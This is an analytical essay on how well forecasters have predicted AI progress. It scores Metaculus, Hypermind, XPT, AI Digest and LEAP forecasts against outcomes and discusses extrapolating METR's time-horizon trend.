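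Lohn also thinks a single probability doesn't show how little the forecaster knows. He describes a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three sides that nobody has seen. Going by the visible sides, the chance of rolling a star is 1/3, but depending on the unseen sides, it could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. He would report both the lower figure, which he calls belief, and the upper one, which he calls plausibility. Two people could each put the chance of extinction from AI at 25%, one with solid evidence for and against it and the other with almost none. The plausibility of extinction would be 25% for the first and over 99% for the second.

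These problems matter little for forecasts of benchmark scores or company revenue. Both have measured histories, and their outcomes arrive soon enough for forecasters to build a track record. Scaling laws also give some theoretical support for the benchmark forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, calling milestone forecasts "more achievable and meaningful" and accepting that skill at some milestones is evidence of skill at others.

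Narayanan and Kapoor objected that precise milestones tend to be trivial. When they wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus had given a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor thought 96% was about right, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science. They didn't think such exams could show whether AI would replace workers. The date of human-level AI is harder to forecast than revenue but easier than extinction. Forecasters have plenty of relevant data, but no past cases and no accepted theory of how much capability is enough.

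The essay is also specifically about public policy, where governments have to justify burdensome restrictions to people who disagree with them. A company can act on its own hunches, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies using these forecasts.

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people who refuse to give numbers make forecasts anyway. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. She also thinks a rough number is better than a vague phrase, since people understand phrases like "very unlikely" in very different ways. Press commentary was divided before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Al Jazeera ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine" two weeks before it happened. The Metaculus crowd had put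 the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February, 13 days before the invasion.

People can misread numbers too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI catastrophe at only 15%. But if she hadn't given a number, nobody would have noticed that she meant something different by "optimist".

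### Knowing the field

Most people have followed politics all their lives and have a rough idea of how governments behave, but few have a comparable idea of how a language model is trained. This might not matter if superforecasters routinely beat specialists on the specialists' own subjects, as is popularly believed. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Leech and Yagudin, 2022) reviewed the studies behind that belief and found strong evidence that top forecasters beat the public and simple statistical models, but surprisingly little that they beat experts. Nor had anyone shown that they outperform intelligence analysts with access to classified information. The Institute for Progress' *Can policymakers trust forecasters* concludes that the best forecasters seem only slightly better than experts.

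The XPT provides similar evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about AI and other subjects that resolved by mid-2025.

Long-range technology forecasts may need even more specialist knowledge. Sempere cites the programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists. Those who applied a few big ideas to everything, with what Luu calls a "cocktail party idea level of understanding", did badly. The more accurate ones knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes. Tetlock's best forecasters often worked outside their own fields, but they made up for it by studying the data closely.

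Many forecasters do little research on AI questions. Sempere blames the incentives, because platforms pay little or nothing and Metaculus's scoring encouraged people to answer many questions. The member of Samotsvety who collected its forecasts guessed that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI on Metaculus had done the equivalent of reading one long report on the risks.

Technical knowledge isn't enough either. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open maths problem was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Many researchers know how to build a model but have never had to forecast when something will happen. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who forecast AI capabilities well may also be worse at forecasting the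 politics around AI.

This suggests relying on people who have both kinds of skill, but there is little agreement on how to rank those who have only one. Samotsvety's organiser, who admits to bias, ranked people with good judgement and long study of AI risk first, Samotsvety second, superforecasters third, and AI specialists with good judgement but little forecasting experience fourth. Narayanan and Kapoor would also trust forecasters over AI experts, if they had to trust either. They cite research in which experts did worse, but Leech and Yagudin found little support for that claim.

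Scores on AI questions could settle how to rank forecasters. Sempere describes asking the same people short-term and long-term questions about AI, waiting for the short-term ones to resolve, and giving more weight to the long-term forecasts of whoever did best. This method tests knowledge of AI and forecasting skill together, and LEAP's search for top AI forecasters is a step towards it. Sempere calls the method a "Faustian bargain", because success over months doesn't guarantee success over decades. It also can't help if nobody in the group has thought of the right explanation. He notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation devoted to the dangers of advanced AI, failed to predict the rise of large language models.

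Even so, Sempere thinks forecasting "does OK" compared with other ways people try to make sense of AI, such as books, think-tank reports, online argument and deference to famous intellectuals. Scenario planning might be worse, because it can assume even more about the shape of events and may not show when all the scenarios are wrong. He would rather listen to a brilliant theorist who understood where AI was going. But outsiders would first have to identify that theorist, and one of the few ways to do so is to have all the candidates write down probabilities and see who turns out to be right.

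## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasters have made numerical predictions about AI progress since at least 2019, and researchers can now compare many of them with what happened. The usual summary, that nearly everyone expected too little, has been true in most rounds of forecasts about tests of language models' abilities and, since 2025, of forecasts about revenue. The results of other forecasts about AI are much more mixed.

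### Metaculus, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with prize money for participants. The questions' horizons ran from six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the crowd's final forecasts on the 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

The questions were about quantities, such as the best score on a benchmark by a certain date, so forecasters gave a probability distribution over possible values. Prieto tested for bias by checking where the true value fell in each distribution. If forecasters expect too little progress, the true values cluster near the top of their distributions. If they have no bias, the true values fall evenly, with about a tenth in each tenth of the distribution. Over all 69 questions, Prieto could not distinguish the pattern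 from an even one.

That happened because errors cancelled out. The crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that. Prieto suspects that some of these measures have little to do with AI progress. Some questions were about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month window may depend on conference deadlines. Without those questions, the tournament's results look more like those of later tournaments.

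The crowd wasn't very accurate either. On Metaculus's log score, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range gets zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site, and about 30% of the forecasts did no better than the even spread. A smaller Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020 scored higher, averaging 1.77, though only 11 of its numerical questions had resolved. Its participants were a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts, which may explain the difference.

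The crowd did poorly both about two years ahead and less than a year ahead, and its longer-range forecasts scored no worse. This is some evidence against the idea that AI gets easier to forecast as the horizon shrinks, but the poor short-range scores weaken it because they left little room for longer-range forecasts to do worse.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on Hypermind, another forecasting platform. Between 60 and 70 participants forecast the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The two benchmarks for language models were MATH, a set of competition maths problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and resistance to images altered to fool the system.

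When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 6.9%. Forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% intervals. Video recognition was slightly above the forecast (75.3% against 73.0%), and resistance to altered images was slightly below it (66.6% against 70.4%).

Forecasters greatly underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark, but only because Google published its 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecasters would have been too optimistic. Still, a good forecast would have allowed for a jump that large. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and even that group gave only about a 25% chance that the score would pass 50.3% by 2026.

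Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution, and the MMLU result, 86.4%, was at the 66th, so both were fairly near the middle of what he predicted. Sarma and colleagues report that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress the most. They also report that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year but superforecasters had not.

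The claim about researchers is weakly supported. In the first year, nobody had collected researchers' forecasts, so Steinhardt relied on conversations and his own expectations. In the second year, he used experts' written forecasts from the XPT, but these were for 2024, so he could judge them only provisionally. Researchers may have done better in the second year partly because they had been asked for numerical forecasts.

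### Superforecasters and experts in 2022

The XPT offers a cleaner comparison, because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions at the same time. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of its 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. Some of the largest surprises were about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute has published the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

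| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

When these probabilities are scored as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Answering 50% to every question would have scored better, at 0.25. The comparison is harsh because all four outcomes favoured anyone who leaned towards fast progress. The olympiad question also asked for a year, so if AI had still not won gold, the question would be open and would not count in the forecasters' favour.

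The two groups were still about equally accurate over all 38 questions, perhaps because on the climate questions the experts overestimated progress in green technology even more than the superforecasters did. The experts' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, the experts' median was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

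The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and somewhat more accurate on climate. If that is why the two groups tied, the tie doesn't show that they were equally good at forecasting AI, but it is still a reason to treat experts' favourite technologies with scepticism by default. In 2022, a forecaster would have needed a specific reason to abandon that scepticism for language models but keep it for hydrogen.

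Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of XPT participants. But individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two mechanical rules, the no-change forecast and trend extrapolation. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but not that it beat trend extrapolation.

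The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Many of the 38 questions had little to do with AI, and the no-change forecast's lead can't have come from the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply.

### The AI Digest survey

The website AI Digest ran a survey on what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. It recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its newsletter. The research group Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw a greater than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

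People like this are supposed to be the ones who fall for hype. On benchmarks, their median forecasts were good.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
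| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Around the time of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores on SWE-Bench Verified to 71.7% and on FrontierMath to 24%, but only some respondents knew this. Even from these higher starting points, a forecast of no change would have missed the four percentage scores by an average of 30 points, compared with 10 for the median forecasts.

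The forecasts were least accurate on Cybench, where respondents underestimated progress. Epoch AI suspects, based on the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts, that some never extrapolated the existing trend and just remarked that the test looked hard. Many also thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, since skill at hacking invites scrutiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents slightly overestimated progress.

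The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI raised all three. Respondents hadn't expected models to give people with only basic training much help in creating CBRN threats. The three forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, no better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time, though three questions are very few.

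Survey respondents were least accurate about revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had already reached $6.4 billion by December 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling Epoch AI's figure would have given only $19.2 billion, so the outdated starting figure explains only a small part of the error. Revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, and people rarely forecast growth that fast.

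Respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did, up from roughly 0.4%.

Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that these people were not accurate about benchmarks just because they believed in fast progress in a year when progress happened to be fast. Respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest, but were about as accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups were interested in AI and were forecasting only a year ahead, which probably helped them more than their views of the 2030s did.

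### LEAP and the forecasts for 2026

LEAP's early forecasts have aged badly. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored them in October 2026 along with his own.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 53% by end of 2025 |
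| Time horizon at 80% success | Most panelists: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most panelists: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which reached the LiveCodeBench Pro score that the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute itself pointed out that the model had scored 33%. By Todd's account, AI also reached the year-end time-horizon forecast in the same month that LEAP's survey opened.

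Todd predicted faster progress than most of the panel but still underestimated it on both benchmarks. In three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his stated interval, and the other two forecasts were much too low. He thinks superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, in his view, and only slightly. What they said would happen in six months mostly happened in six to 18.

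Scoring year-end forecasts in October can reveal underestimates but not overestimates, though. If someone forecast 3 hours by December and AI got there in April, the forecast was too low, but nobody can call a forecast of 30 hours too high until the year is over. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 is probably too high, but he can't confirm that yet. His tally therefore leans towards underestimates, although timing can't explain misses of several years.

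Part of the rise in FrontierMath scores from 40% to 94% may come from a better test. On 12 June 2026 its makers released a new version that fixed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A model may lose points on a faulty problem even if its mathematics is right. But the forecasters' errors were already visible on the old version, where AI had passed Todd's figure for the end of 2026 a year early.

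Forecasters expected AI's first major mathematical results later than anything in the table. The December 2024 survey of AI researchers had a median date of 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. According to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance of it happening that year.

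According to Todd, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, forecasters who said 5% a few months beforehand score 0.90 on the question, so the short horizon didn't help them. Todd attributes his own error to expecting a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas. That distinction seemed reasonable, but the hundreds of open problems that AI had solved by October suggest that the gap was narrow. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who saw this progress coming, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". But so many public figures make predictions about AI that somebody was bound to be right, so one correct forecast is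 weak evidence of Schmidt's good judgement.

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Even Todd, in a March 2025 article that argued for a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, wrote that most of the economy would carry on "pretty much as normal for a while". The forecasters' accuracy counts in their favour, but the no-change forecast would have given the same answer.

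### The record of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about AI companies automating their own research. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period because events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, though many readers took it as the extreme case. It underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

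The 70% to 90% figure is the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario. The scenario describes the course of events its writers thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast, so progress somewhat behind the scenario is roughly what they should have expected.

By one measure, AI has since moved ahead of the scenario. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues considered an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario. This is an estimate that depends on a guess, whereas revenue and test scores are measured directly. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be much lower.

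The accuracy of *AI 2027* so far is also weaker evidence for its conclusion than it looks. Its unusual claims are about 2027, when it predicts that automated research will take over and progress will become very fast. A sceptic who expected steady improvement in 2025 and 2026 and nothing dramatic afterwards would have agreed with most of the story up to now.

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before he worked on *AI 2027*. It described chatbots that would write notes to themselves while reasoning and then develop into agents. It also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Nardo checked each claim and found that the technical forecasts held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not.

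### One surprise or many

The arithmetic of linked errors gives some support to the experts who deny that AI is a forecasting anomaly.

The superforecasters gave the four XPT surprises probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. The four are clearly not independent, since one advance in training can make all of them more likely. The chance of seeing all four was therefore at most 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one, or about 1 in 43. If they were independent, the chance would be the product of the four probabilities, about 1 in 32,000, which is too small to put down to bad luck.

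The truth lies somewhere in between, and an invented model shows where it might be. Suppose the superforecasters thought there was a 10% chance that language models would improve rapidly. If that happened, they gave MATH a 60% chance of reaching its score, MMLU 50%, QuALITY 80% and the olympiad gold 20%. If it didn't, they gave each outcome a low enough chance that its overall probability matched their actual forecast. All four outcomes would then happen together about once in 200 times, so a forecaster who makes many predictions will occasionally have luck this bad.

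Linkage between the outcomes also weakens the case for preferring the experts. The four results would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent, but by less than 4 to 1 if they were fully linked. The experts would still be ahead, but that may reflect a single correct judgement, that language models were about to get much better.

However, forecasters have now underestimated AI progress in several rounds. Their forecasts were too low on MATH in 2022, on the XPT's benchmarks by 2024 and 2025, and on LEAP's in 2025 and 2026. The later rounds should count for more, because their participants could read about the earlier misses. At least one XPT participant cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress, and the group still underestimated it. But there may have been only a few separate surprises, since much of the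 error since 2025 comes from one development, the speed-up in AI progress in 2024, which many people expected to fade. If there have been three independent surprises, an unbiased forecaster who is as likely to be too high as too low would be too low on all three one time in eight.

The evidence that forecasters were overconfident is stronger than the evidence that they were biased in either direction. In Steinhardt's first year, two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Prieto also found overconfidence, but in forecasts that erred in the opposite direction. When the Metaculus crowd was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of its forecast than between the 10th and 50th percentiles.

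The distinction matters for human-level AI because bias and overconfidence need different corrections. A biased forecaster should move the whole forecast earlier, while an overconfident one should widen it, putting more probability on both the next few years and the second half of the century.

The AI Digest survey is the best evidence that forecasting errors were not all bad luck. Its respondents were forecasting during the same speed-up that the LEAP panel failed to anticipate, and their median was close on most of the benchmarks. People who followed the field and looked only a year ahead therefore had the information they needed. But the same respondents were off by nearly half on revenue, so following the field helped only where they could extrapolate from a good series of past scores.

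### Signs of learning

In the spring of 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey, nine months earlier, about how important AI would be by 2040. Respondents answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking inventions. Credit cards are at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity is at level 8 (a technology of the century), and agriculture is at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, among people who took both surveys, superforecasters had raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06, halving the gap between the two groups. The public's average had barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

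The superforecasters, who had underestimated progress the most, also made the largest revisions. It is unclear whether they have revised their forecasts enough. Forecasters who use all their information should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they expect to raise a forecast next year, they have reason to raise it today. A single upward revision is consistent with this, but if the superforecasters keep raising their forecasts in later LEAP surveys, that would suggest they are updating too little each time. However, about 74% of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% lowered it by more than that.

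Some forecasts for 2026 can nearly be scored, unlike a revised opinion about 2040. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made predictions about ten tasks, an easier and a harder one in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and 20% for each harder one. She reviewed these predictions in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

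By then, AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks. It could play a Pokémon game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, and it had solved the hardest problem at that summer's maths olympiad, where several systems got perfect scores. It could probably also produce a passable visual novel (a simple story game) from a one-paragraph prompt, and it seemed close to making a coherent four-minute film. Cotra couldn't find a clear case of AI organising a child's birthday party for 20 guests, though every part of that seemed within reach. Among the harder tasks, AI had proved new theorems of the kind that leading journals publish, but it might not have been able to write the papers well enough, and it was far from being able to organise a wedding.

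Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. The error looks smaller when measured against her own probabilities. She gave five tasks an 80% chance of being achieved by December and another five a 20% chance, so the expected number of successes was five. By mid-August, about 60% of the way from the forecast to the deadline, AI had achieved three or four, compared with three at an even pace. She did worse outside the ten tasks, and her forecast of the time horizon on software tasks already looked too low in early March. When she made the predictions, several people whose judgement she respects had told her that her forecasts were probably too bold.

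She also doubts that she should mechanically raise her probabilities for the most extreme milestones, even though the early ones came ahead of schedule. She picked tasks that are easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI too.

The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

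## How far trends in AI capability can be extrapolated

Continuing a trend beat most individual forecasters in the XPT, and it needs no opinion about how AI works. It still requires judgement, because whoever draws the line has to make several choices:

1. Choose a measure with a few years of history, such as a benchmark score.
2. Choose a scale on which past progress looks roughly straight. A quantity that keeps doubling curves upwards on an ordinary graph but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one, where every doubling has the same height.
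3. Choose a window, meaning the stretch of the past that the line has to fit.
4. Extend the line to the date in question.
5. State how wrong the answer could be, allowing for noise in the data and for a change in the rate.

Two people with the same data can make different choices and end up a factor of five apart after only one year.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The AI Futures Project called METR's time-horizon series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. To build it, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then ran AI models on the same tasks.

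The collection has since grown to 228 tasks, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR gets from these tasks to a single number. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. Each AI then attempts the task several times without help. For each AI, METR fits a curve that relates success to length:

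log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The number a is higher for more capable AIs, and b is how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

If an invented AI has a = 4.2 and b = 0.6, with task length measured in minutes, its log-odds of success are zero at 2⁷ minutes, or about two hours. It therefore has "a two-hour time horizon", which means it fails half of all two-hour tasks. The curve predicts 80% success, or odds of 4 to 1, on 26-minute tasks. It predicts 99% success on 38-second tasks, though a curve fitted mostly to longer tasks may not be accurate for such short ones.

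METR then plots each AI's horizon against its release date. Since 2019, the points have fallen fairly close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The method does not guarantee this, because METR calculates the horizons without using release dates.

The human completion times are the weakest data. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, which matter most for recent models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

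Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the level of the trend line much more than its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while the horizons themselves could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double about every four months, that shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about five months, which is tolerable. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that might change the slope. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, those tasks look shorter than they would for a typical engineer, and growth has been faster than the graph shows.

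METR's formula assumes a straight-line relationship between task length and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let the relationship curve, and their model predicted AI's successes better. In it, a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so a trend that starts with GPT-4 includes this easier period and may overstate how quickly AI was improving.

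### Which stretch of the past to continue

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour, and METR's published doubling time was seven months. Continuing that trend for 20 months gives a horizon of about 7 hours in November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, almost four times the projection. Reaching 27 hours implies an average doubling time of about 4.2 months since March 2025.

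Someone who started later and chose a shorter window could have been wrong in the other direction. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5.3 hours. It also published doubling times for three windows. The last column shows the horizon each implies a year after the model's release.

| Window | Doubling time | Implied horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
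| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 92 hours |

The reported 27 hours falls between the first two, but it doesn't show which window was best, because METR had switched to a new, harder set of tasks. Kinniment and colleagues give a current doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, so 27 hours now implies about 2.7 hours a year ago, half of what METR measured for Opus 4.5. Growth may have been uneven, or the same AI may have a shorter horizon on the new tasks.

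Changing the tasks has altered the trend before. When METR revised its task collection in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the AI models themselves had not changed. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks are better but come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

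Forecasters have argued about which period to extrapolate from since at least the summer of 2025. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that time horizons were doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was possible, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by then, and concluded that AI was only somewhat ahead of its old pace. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable results) took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. The argument is sensible, but METR's latest doubling time still implies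 tenfold growth a year.

Knowing why progress sped up makes the faster trend easier to trust and shows where it might not apply. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and laboratories can train AI with reinforcement learning. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems in which models have no external tools, though Epoch AI warns that the WeirdML data cover too short a period to show a change reliably. Still, a forecaster could reasonably use the recent rate for coding and the earlier, slower rate for a field such as legal advice.

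The alternative is to blend the old rate with the new, as Todd did in 2025, but his forecasts came out too low. If progress will follow one trend or the other, it is unlikely to end up near the average of the two. The table's trends give 19 and 92 hours, so a forecaster who cannot choose between them should put substantial probability near each figure. A narrow interval around a median of 42 hours would express confidence in an outcome the forecaster has no particular reason to expect.

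*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell when to abandon a trend. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the long-run rate implied a time horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 because recent progress looked faster, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Weeks later METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

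As of November, Cotra's January forecast looks better than her revised one. If the 27-hour figure grows at METR's latest rate, it will reach about 35 hours by the end of December, inside her original range. The revised forecast may still be right about what AI can do, because the new tasks may be harder than the ones she had in mind and the companies have stronger models that they haven't released. But the measurement that led her to revise had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as she pointed out. A single estimate that uncertain shouldn't change a forecast fourfold, though she also took into account that AI agents had written a browser and a C compiler.

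Statistical intervals cover only part of the possible error. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. At those rates, a time horizon of exactly 5.3 hours would grow to between 26 and 57 hours after one year and to roughly 120 to 600 hours after two. This range widens quickly even though it leaves out any error in the starting figure and any change in the growth rate.

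A sudden change can put the outcome far outside such an interval. Researchers have also measured time horizons for models that must answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites a median projection, based on seven years of data up to April 2026, that these horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Only five months after that data ends, GPT-6 Astra is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solves nearly everything in the test, but even its lower limit of 8 minutes is above the 2028 figure.

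### Scores that stop at 100%

A straight line fitted to rising percentage scores eventually passes 100%, which is impossible, whereas a time horizon can keep doubling. Some forecasters make the equivalent mistake without fitting a line. Epoch AI found that some people in the AI Digest survey had forecast scores above the theoretical maximum of about 1.82 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems.

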